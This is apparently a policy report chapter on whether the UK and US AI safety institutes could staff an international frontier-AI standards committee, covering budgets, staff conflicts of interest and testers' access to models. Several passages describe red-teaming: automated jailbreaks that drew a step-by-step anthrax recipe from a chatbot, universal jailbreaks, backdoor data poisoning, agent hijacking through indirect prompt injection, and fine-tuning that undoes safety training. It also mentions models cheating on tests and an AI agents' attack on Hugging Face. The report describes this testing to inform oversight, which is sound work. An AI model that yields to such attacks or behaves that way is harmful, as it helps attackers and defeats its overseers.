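These people cover many of the subjects a committee would need, including hacking, safeguards, ways to supervise a model that does not behave as intended, and models' ability to copy themselves or manipulate people. The institute's list of example research areas does not include incident investigation, but Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue AI agents.

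The institute's funding looks fairly secure. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, notes that the government awarded it £240 million in 2025, which would last more than three and a half years at the current rate of spending. The Budget added £120 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is partly for developing technical standards. A specialist considering a pay cut to join can therefore reasonably expect the institute to exist in three years.

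CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set up the institute under an executive order and named its first leaders in February 2024. According to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*, the first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had led the development of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide. So one of the institute's first leaders already knew how to write guidance for industry.

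CAISSI's current headcount is uncertain, but its budget puts a rough limit on it. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a technical specialist at the institute costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. CAISSI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year:

$15 million ÷ $350,000 = about 43 people

Paying that many people would leave nothing for computing or contractors. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which fits a CAISI headcount in the thirties or low forties. CAISI has had departures, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so the number may now be lower.

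The Associated Press put the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The estimates differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year, while Transformer added half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

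At $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which gives these ratios:

| CAISSI's annual budget | Amount | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress only | $10 million | 8.9 |
| With half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| President's request for the 2027 fiscal year | $27 million | 3.3 |
| IFP's estimate for all of CAISSI's duties | $84 million | 1.1 |

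The lower figure is the better guide to the future, because the loan covered only fiscal years that had ended when the Associated Press reported in November. The comparison also leaves out Britain's extra £120 million, which the Treasury announced as a total rather than an annual sum.

IFP reached its $84 million estimate by pricing the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI. It assumed that most sets of tests could run for many years before needing major updates. That looks optimistic, because METR's time-horizon tests stopped giving reliable results for the best models within months. The true cost is probably higher. IFP also priced a minimal version of the institute, with only a small team to represent the United States in international standards bodies, at $26 million a year. CAISI's actual budget is well below that.

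Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. UK AISI is an ordinary part of a ministry, so ministers could presumably shrink or merge it without a new law. No law sets out CAISI's duties either, and the AI Action Plan that lists many of them is not binding.

### Faults that government testers found

Reporters have watched UK AISI's staff at work. *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a New York Times report by Satariano and Mozur that Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic, describes four staff members trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used their own program to send it thousands of automated questions and instructions, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get past the latest ChatGPT version's safeguards against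 helping hackers.

According to the same report, UK AISI staff had found serious weaknesses in every leading model they tested. Beaumont (2025) writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the staff worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of flaws in safeguards against biological misuse, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. They also ran what he calls the largest study so far of backdoor data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how it behaves later.

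Beaumont was the institute's director and had a strong incentive to present its year well, but the developers' reports support his account. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered. Companies get some credit for accepting outside tests, but they are unlikely to invent flaws in their own products.

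Neither document lists a flaw that CAISI found, which Transformer treats as a sign that the British testers are better at this work. They may be, but the gap could also exist because CAISI has agreements to share its results with developers confidentially, and because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

UK AISI can also work quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April 2026, and it published results six days after the company announced the model. Any group that revises numerical thresholds every few months would need people who can work this quickly.

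Some of the AI Security Institute's research answers questions that a committee would have to ask. For example, the institute found that open-weight models lag closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose the release of a dangerous closed model prompts a committee to propose a standard, and the standard takes 28 months, the minimum for an IAEA Safety Guide. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model 21 to 24 months before the standard comes out. A committee that knew this would probably want an interim measure.

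Other numbers are less useful. According to Beaumont, a project with the testing company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but a total like that depends heavily on how many attacks people tried and is a poor guide to how serious the vulnerabilities were.

CAISI's most relevant public work is on agent hijacking, which uses indirect prompt injection to take control of an AI agent. Its staff built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to test whether hidden instructions would take over an agent working there (NIST, 2026). They later automated the attacks with an evolutionary search, which tries many attacks, keeps and varies the most successful, and repeats. The staff can then measure how much effort it takes to break each model.

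NIST says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. If a draft standard required models to withstand a fixed list of attacks, a developer could train its model to resist those attacks and still release an insecure product. A delegate who had used CAISI's program could explain the problem and suggest measuring how much effort an attacker needs instead.

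Some of CAISI's other work would be harder to bring to an international committee. It compares American models with Chinese ones, and the AI Action Plan calls for testing whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Chinese members could fairly object to that choice of subject, though they could still check the test methods if CAISI published them.

CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. UK AISI's figure of 30 counts models, and testers can evaluate one model several times, so CAISI had not necessarily done more evaluations. CAISI also chairs a taskforce on national security testing that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security.

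On this evidence, both institutes could supply committee members who can judge a draft standard on hacking or safeguards. The case is stronger for UK AISI, because its staff have found faults in several recent models and the developers have confirmed them.

### From testing to writing standards

A team that breaks a safeguard in six hours has shown that the safeguard can be broken. A standard has to specify how long a safeguard should hold and what skills and tools the attackers should have. Testing experience helps with these choices, but the people making them also have to decide how much risk is acceptable and write rules that every developer can follow.

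CAISI appears to have put more of its experience into formal guidance than UK AISI has. By March 2026 it had released draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, on running automated tests with valid and reproducible results. NIST had also published documents on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring AI after release, and it planned guidelines on agent security. Such guidance could help a committee avoid mistakes such as setting a 40-hour time horizon without saying how to score cheating. But NIST describes the guidelines as covering how to run a test, so a committee would still have to decide which result should delay a release.

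NIST is also piloting a way to get its texts into formal standards, called "zero drafts". Its staff write a first version of a standard, collect public comments and then submit the text to a standards organisation. By March 2026 they had published outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting data sets and models, but not the full texts. Responsibility for international standards seems to lie largely with another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, whose goals include positioning the United States to "dominate" AI technical standards. Even so, CAISI's testers and NIST's standards specialists work for the same agency.

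The American government has given the work most like a frontier AI committee's to agencies other than CAISSI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", as Senator Budd (2026) explained in a letter to White House officials. An American delegation would therefore probably need people from CAISSI, the Information Technology Laboratory and the security agencies, which could not share their classified benchmarks.

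UK AISI has influenced how others test models mainly through free software. Its staff wrote Inspect, a set of evaluation tools used by governments, companies and universities in several countries, according to Beaumont. Shared software makes it easier for testers to compare methods and repeat each other's work, which is part of a testing standard's purpose. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to exchange staff and develop international best practice for testing, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

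In 2024, Kristina Fort was already writing about what AI safety institutes could contribute to international standards, but UK AISI does not seem to have had a clear role in drafting them until late 2026. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also offered other countries the institute's expertise.

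Burnham's four proposed guardrails are far from being standards. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks. To turn that into a standard, UK AISI would have to define who counts as independent, which records a company must show them, and how long before a release the check must happen. The work it publishes for the Miami meeting should be better evidence of its ability to write standards than anything it has produced so far.

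It may also run into a limit that governments cannot remove by hiring more people. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If they are right, developers lack that evidence too, so even a committee full of former developer staff could not name a safeguard that it knew would work for much stronger models. It could still write rules on testing, reporting and outside checks.

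### How the United States sidelined its testers

CAISI had at least three leaders in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director in August. In November, the Associated Press reported that the institute still had no permanent leader.

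During the same months, the government made CAISI's work harder to see. In May, the Commerce Department removed details of the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI also had little influence on major decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline, but Transformer reported that the results had little effect on what happened. The institute also played little part when officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

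Staff were still testing models in July, according to two people who spoke to Transformer, so they did not immediately lose their skills when publishing halted. But the halt made those skills much less useful to a committee, because a delegate can hardly ask other states to accept a threshold based on a test they are not allowed to read, and outside researchers cannot correct mistakes in it. The halt could also make recruitment harder, because the freedom to publish helps attract researchers to government.

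The decision had little support among CAISI's likely critics. Budd, a Republican like the president, asked the White House to let the institute publish where possible, arguing that its findings help American researchers and developers. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

The White House then took more direct control. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House and have them report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If the institute has about 40 people, losing three of its most senior officials would be a serious cut to its management, even if they remained involved. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been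 asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics worry that the administration could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security issue, which leads to more secrecy and less attention to privacy and civil rights.

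There is also a case for the move. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could make CAISSI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions about AI. That argument is somewhat persuasive, because the institute's place inside NIST did not protect Burns's job or give its test results much influence.

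British experience partly supports it too. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A month later the institute got its extra £120 million. Burnham also asked the institute to publish its letter about the growing risks, even though the letter was alarming.

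So an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish, though nobody knows how UK AISI would fare under a prime minister who wanted its findings kept quiet. In the United States, the benefits have yet to appear. In November, the Associated Press still put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, and the institute had not resumed publishing.

A reporting line to the White House would matter on an ICAO-style commission of independent experts, because other members would have good reason to wonder whether a CAISI official was giving her own technical opinion. It would matter less on an IAEA-style committee, where members speak for their countries and other states would not be surprised if an American member followed the president's policy.

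The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee was considering in the summer of 2026, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for an administration to close the institute, and a more stable employer would probably attract better candidates. The act might not stop a president from replacing the director or telling the staff not to publish.

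## Former developer staff, secondees and contractors in government institutes

Many senior staff at both institutes gained their expertise at AI developers. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became UK AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the head of AI safety at the US institute, CAISI, was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or getting models to behave as intended.

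As far as anyone outside can tell, all four are ordinary employees of their institutes. Secondees, contractors and partners also help governments, but without joining the staff. The partners work unpaid because they want something else from the arrangement. A standards committee would have quite different reasons to trust or distrust each group, so they should not all be treated as industry people inside government.

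### Employees who used to work for a developer

Former employees of AI developers know which tests their old company tried and dropped, how much effort went into a safeguard, and who decides whether a model is ready. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from repeating the details, but they can still recognise an implausible answer from a developer. Once their knowledge of particular models is out of date, their main advantage is their skill in testing.

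A former developer employee on a government salary may still own shares in the developer, have friends there, or hope to go back. The shares are the easiest of these ties to check. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before he would have gained any equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Officials who have given up their shares, at a large financial cost, are easier to believe for the same reason.

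Former employees can also be biased against their old company. A developer could reasonably object if the only person setting its threshold had resigned in protest over its safety record.

Employees usually leave more behind than secondees or contractors do, because they have time to write tests, document them and train colleagues. It also matters whether departing staff move elsewhere in government or to a developer, because their new employer gains what they have learned. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), so the British state kept his knowledge.

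Even a permanent contract does not guarantee continuity. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, the ministry that housed UK AISI. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any organisation like DSIT's replacement would take 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

### The removal of Collin Burns

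People can also lose government jobs because they worked at a developer. Accounts differ on how Collin Burns's four days as director of the American institute ended. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Sources told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

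A financial conflict of interest is not the deciding factor in either version. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and Christiano's years there did not stop him from running AI safety at the institute. Which developer a person had worked for seems to have mattered more than having worked for a developer at all.

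Under ordinary conflict rules, the government could have kept Burns and excluded him from decisions about Anthropic. That would have been awkward, because Anthropic's Mythos was probably the most urgent model the institute had to test that spring. But by removing him, the government also lost his help with every other company's models. Fall came from government science, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science, but he resigned after three months. He was the third head of the institute to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

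An Anthropic researcher thinking about a government post now has to consider that she could lose it for having worked at the company, even if she sells all her shares.

### Secondees and guest researchers

A secondee from a developer can bring the most recent knowledge, since she may have been working on an unreleased model a month earlier. But she also expects to go back, and knowing which conclusions would make her return uncomfortable can affect her work even if she does not deliberately favour her employer. When she leaves, the government keeps her written work and what colleagues learned from her.

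Secondments into the British government typically last three months to two years, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Like the Tech Force's fellows, secondees would normally leave before an IAEA-style standard was finished.

The best-documented British cases come from DSIT's policy work rather than from UK AISI. Shone (2026), in the openDemocracy news article *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior staff to work in DSIT. Faculty, a British AI company, had also placed an employee there. One TBI staff member wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan during an 11-month secondment. He may have exaggerated his role, but if his account is accurate,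 a secondee from an organisation that campaigns on AI policy helped write the government's main AI plan.

The article also covers Laura Gilbert, a senior civil servant who had led the government's AI programme. She left, returned to the ministry as a secondee for four months, and then became TBI's head of AI. The article described her return as a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Gilbert told openDemocracy that she returned on secondment from the Ellison Institute to help her technical team move into DSIT and to hand over to her interim replacement. Both descriptions may be fair, since a technical team needs a proper handover and the ministry relied for four months on someone who had already left for an outside employer.

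None of these organisations is a leading frontier developer. A similar secondment from OpenAI or Anthropic would be much harder to defend if the secondee sat on a committee that decides what those companies must do.

The ministry also had an open scheme, the DSIT Fellowship. One round offered 25 experts from universities and industry part-time secondments of 12 months, according to Government Transformation's *Government seeks top tech talent to drive AI reform*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Fellowship Cohort 4 Brochure* advertised a later one for autumn 2026. Fellows join policy teams, so they could help officials follow a committee's discussions, but they are unlikely to spend their time running tests.

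The nearest American equivalent to a secondee is the guest researcher, who works at a government laboratory without becoming a federal employee. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in hacking and biosecurity to join the institute as federal employees, as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations. The invitation does not specify how many guests CAISI would take or who would pay them. CAISI has about 40 people, so even five guests from one company would make up a large share of those working there.

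### Contractors and evaluators for hire

Contractors can supply skills that an institute needs only occasionally, such as a team of toxicologists for six weeks. But contractors mainly want to win the next contract, so they may hesitate to tell a government that a test it favours is useless. Those that also work for developers may earn more from the companies they assess than from the government.

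Developers already choose many of their own evaluators. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. This is an overstatement, since UK AISI's findings appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports. But a vendor that embarrasses a developer may well lose future work from it. The Associated Press pointed out that developers can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them.

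Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers and assign an evaluator to each job. Evaluators would have less reason to please the company they were examining. But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its evaluator could presumably leave the scheme. The clearinghouse would also have little choice of evaluators in subjects where only two or three firms are competent. A government that chose and paid its own contractors would get some of the same benefit without a new organisation.

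A government that buys only a report has just the contractor's conclusions when the contract ends. If the contract also requires the contractor to hand over the test questions, the software and full records of what each model did, government staff can run the test again on next year's models.

### Unpaid partners and the DualChem test

The developers are UK AISI's most important partners. Kanishka Narayan, a minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's close collaboration with them allowed the two sides to share information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025 and joined a research partnership with DSIT that July, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official advice on the former prime minister's job with the company.

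In return, developers learn about flaws in their models early and gain regular contact with officials. Developers can usually withdraw at any time, and testers who know this have a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks them to be.

CAISSI also partners with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 realistic questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

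Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. They also answered most of the questions they had rated as potentially harmful, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale and the institute worked under a cooperative research agreement (CRADA). American law does not let an agency pay its partner under such an agreement, so Scale was not CAISI's contractor in this project. It still had commercial reasons to take part. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, said the company could easily build more tests of this kind in any field the government cares about. Scale is also tied to a developer, Meta, which bought a 49 per cent stake in it in 2025.

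### No published count

Neither institute appears to have published a breakdown of its staff by type of employment. UK AISI says its 100 or more technical staff have experience in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, but does not say how many came from developers or are on loan. The institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that one of the institute's managers was leaving to run the foundation. That total presumably includes policy and administrative staff, and it does not separate out secondees or contractors.

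In December 2025 a minister, Ian Murray, answered a parliamentary question about DSIT's staffing by referring to national statistics for temporary civil servants and to the ministry's accounts for spending on consultants (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)). Neither source has separate figures for UK AISI.

The British government has counted contractors in its cyber security teams. A 2023 survey found 295, along with 251 vacancies, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about government cybersecurity roles* (2025). A count for a single institute would be much easier. Members of Parliament could ask for one, though they have had trouble even arranging a meeting with UK AISI. The Commons business committee requested a meeting in July 2026, and in September its chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months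 to answer and had then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

Outsiders therefore cannot measure how much UK AISI depends on secondees and contractors. Its published information is as consistent with 95 permanent technical employees and 5 secondees or contractors as it is with a 60–40 split.

### Whether the institute could reject bad work

Even a full count would not show how much an institute depends on outsiders. An institute with 95 permanent staff depends heavily on them if only one secondee understands its biology tests, while one with 40 contractors may be safe if three employees can check everything the contractors do. The nuclear regulators' idea of an intelligent customer suggests a better test of dependence, which is whether the institute's own staff could specify the work, repeat a sample of it, and reject a bad result.

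DualChem is a good test case. According to Fenkell, the government chose chemistry as the subject, but a full specification would also have to define who is asking the questions, what tools the model has, and what counts as dangerous help. Scale's research lead worked alongside CAISSI, so the institute's staff may have had a large part in those decisions. The most important decision is probably how dangerous to rate each question. If a standard required models to refuse the most dangerous questions, whoever rated the 600 questions would in effect have written much of the standard.

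Repeating a sample would be fairly cheap. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions have a wrong reference answer, and a government chemist checks 60 questions chosen at random. The probability that she comes across at least one of the faulty ones is roughly:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = about 95 per cent

At an hour per question, that is less than two weeks' work. She would also want to rerun a few of the models to confirm Scale's scores. But she can do both only if she has the questions, which Scale has kept private so that developers cannot train their models on them. However good its chemists are, CAISSI will depend on Scale to repeat the work unless it has its own copy of the questions and permission to use them freely.

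Rejecting a bad result takes more than skill. CAISI's staff have some of the skill, judging by Hamin and Edelman's search for cheating in its old test records. But the partnership with Scale took 20 months to produce its first test, and an official who wanted to discard it would have to explain the delay to her superiors. She would be in a stronger position if another supplier or her own colleagues could produce at least a small replacement. Because of the halt on publishing, outsiders might never learn that CAISI had rejected a test.

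UK AISI would probably do better because it has a larger staff and a record of finding faults in developers' models. It could strengthen the case by publishing an example of outside work it commissioned, checked and rejected.

### Recusal and divestment

One way governments can manage outsiders' conflicts of interest is recusal, which means keeping people out of decisions that affect their own interests. It works reasonably well for an institute that tests one model at a time. For example, a former OpenAI employee who owns OpenAI shares can test Google's models while her colleagues test OpenAI's, although the institute then loses her help with the company she knows best.

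Recusal works badly on a standards committee. A testing threshold applies to every developer, so a member recused from decisions about OpenAI has to stay out of the whole discussion.

Divestment, or selling the shares, solves that problem but costs more. The fullest public example is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of UK AISI's predecessor in June 2023 while holding investments in Anthropic and several other AI companies. He sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other companies within the institute's scope, as well as one in Faculty, which was outside it. He sold at June 2023 prices, which probably cost him a great deal, since Anthropic's value rose enormously in the following years.

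Hogarth kept his shares in a fourth company, Stability AI, but arranged not to profit personally from them. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

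A wealthy investor can accept such terms more easily than an engineer whose shares are most of her savings. The engineer may also be unable to sell her shares. Anthropic has warned that any transfer of its shares without its board's approval is void, and OpenAI also restricts transfers, according to This Week in Startups' *No shares for you*. If a government requires a recruit to sell such shares before she starts, the developer's board can prevent her from taking the job by refusing to approve the sale.

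The Stability AI arrangement suggests a way to avoid this. The recruit could keep her shares but give up any increase in their value after she joins. The agreement would also have to cover losses, because someone who stands to lose money if the price falls still has a reason to protect the company.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave government. British practice is fairly lenient, judging by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT: business appointment rules advice 2025*. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left at the end of February 2025 and joined Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days later. The ministry barred her from dealing with the government for three months and from lobbying it on Anthropic's behalf for a year. It still allowed her to work on the company's new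 memorandum of understanding with the government.

James Lowe, the ministry's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff the next day. He had no waiting period and no specific ban on lobbying, though he had to keep privileged information confidential.

Neither job title mentions UK AISI, and it makes sense to restrict a policy official's lobbying more than an engineer's. For a standards committee, though, the engineer may be the greater risk. A tester who moves to a developer may remember the private questions in a government test or the attacks that worked best. A ban on lobbying doesn't stop her from using that knowledge, and a promise of confidentiality is hard to enforce once she is helping to train the next model.

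A longer waiting period would help because tests and attacks go out of date quickly, but it would also deter recruits. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year at a developer would lose $250,000 in a six-month gap, which is more than a year's pay at the top of UK AISI's scale. The government could pay her salary during the gap. It could also replace the private test questions each time a tester leaves, which might be cheaper and would not deter anyone.

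Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. A committee could publish each member's current employer, recent employers, shares in AI companies and any right to return to a previous job. Other members could then take conflicts of interest into account, though disclosure would not remove them. It would also show when a delegation consists mostly of secondees.

### A ban on developer experience

The strictest rule would exclude anyone who had ever worked for a developer. It would have kept out Leung, Irving and Christiano, and would rule out most people who have trained a leading model.

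One argument for such a ban is that governments have produced capable leaders of their own. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Nate Burnikell, now the institute's chief strategy officer, had worked on the government's pandemic response and its scheme for housing Ukrainian refugees. He later led UK AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. But both men worked alongside a chief scientist and a chief technology officer who had come from developers, and a ban would have left them with a much weaker team to lead.

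A narrower rule would cover only current ties. Voting members could not draw a salary from a developer, hold its shares or have a right to return to it, but could have worked there before. Developers' secondees and contractors could still help draft a standard and run tests for it, as industry's nominees do on ICAO's panels. The rule would disqualify few of a government's existing employees, provided they had sold their shares. Because developers' secondees could not vote, a state whose only frontier specialists were on loan from developers would have to send a generalist to vote, and would need someone at home who could tell her when the secondees were wrong.

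## Access to unreleased models and to computing power

An engineer who leaves a developer for a government institute loses access to that company's unreleased models when she leaves. For her to remain useful to a standards committee, the government has to give her access to new models and the compute to test them. Developers control the models and own much of the compute.

### Testing only what the public can use

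Testers keep their skills current by watching new models fail, cheat and get around safeguards, and by revising tests that stop working. If they have access only to public versions, they learn all this after release, and developers' filters hide some of what the models can do. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, limits on how many requests a customer can send may also leave testers with too few results to draw sound statistical conclusions.

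Access shortly before release can also come too late. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside developers, but the example is a good one.

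### What each level of access reveals

Black-box access means sending a model requests and reading its answers. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside testers of the leading models had little other access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to examine a model's inner workings and the records of how the developer made it.

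| Access | What an expert can do with it | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers | Whether the product fails or gives dangerous help |
| Version with safeguards reduced | Send the same requests and get fewer refusals | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Internal reasoning | Read the unedited chain of thought | Whether the model planned to cheat or suspected a test |
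| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether a little training brings back a hidden ability |
| Weights | Run any calculation on the model | Which inputs break it, and some of what it represents internally |
| Training records | Read the data, code and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the developer's account is complete |

Black-box testing can find a fault but cannot establish that there is none. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind that real users send, and gets no dangerous answers. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about:

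3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03 per cent

A service that handles 100 million requests a day could then give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Attackers do not choose their requests at random, so they may get dangerous answers at a much higher rate.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it works on any kind of model, discloses less than deeper access does, and shows how the system actually behaves. Casper and colleagues would accept its value as a minimum. Black-box results may be enough for a committee to reject a weak safeguard, since one successful attack shows that it can be broken, but they are poor evidence that a safeguard is strong.

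A developer can help testers a good deal by revealing the probability that its model gives to each possible next word. A tester can then calculate, for example, that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of beginning a dangerous answer in a particular way, without asking the question a million times.

With safeguards reduced, the tester can tell whether a model scores low because it lacks an ability or because it refuses to use it. Reading the model's chain of thought also helps with this. Fine-tuning reveals more, because a model trained to refuse often still has the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

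With the weights, a tester can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the answer, and so search for an input that breaks the model instead of guessing. She can also study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If a tester finds nothing in the model's internal activity that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, she has much stronger evidence that it is not tailoring its answers than a black-box tester, who can only compare many answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods were still imperfect in 2024.

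Training records are useful even to people without access to the model. They show which shortcuts the developer took and which tests it has already run, so outsiders can focus on what it hasn't tested. An inspector enforcing a process standard would probably need the records more than the weights, since the standard is about what the company did.

### Time and security

Testers need time as well as access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues report. METR's standard test alone takes one to two weeks. In a few days, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

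Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. The lowest, black-box access with little information, may be enough for a minor update. The highest gives testers access to the model's inner workings and comprehensive records, and suits a model that is a large step up from its predecessor or one whose release depends on the test results. These levels would let a committee write "second-level access" into a standard instead of "appropriate access", the phrase in the European code.

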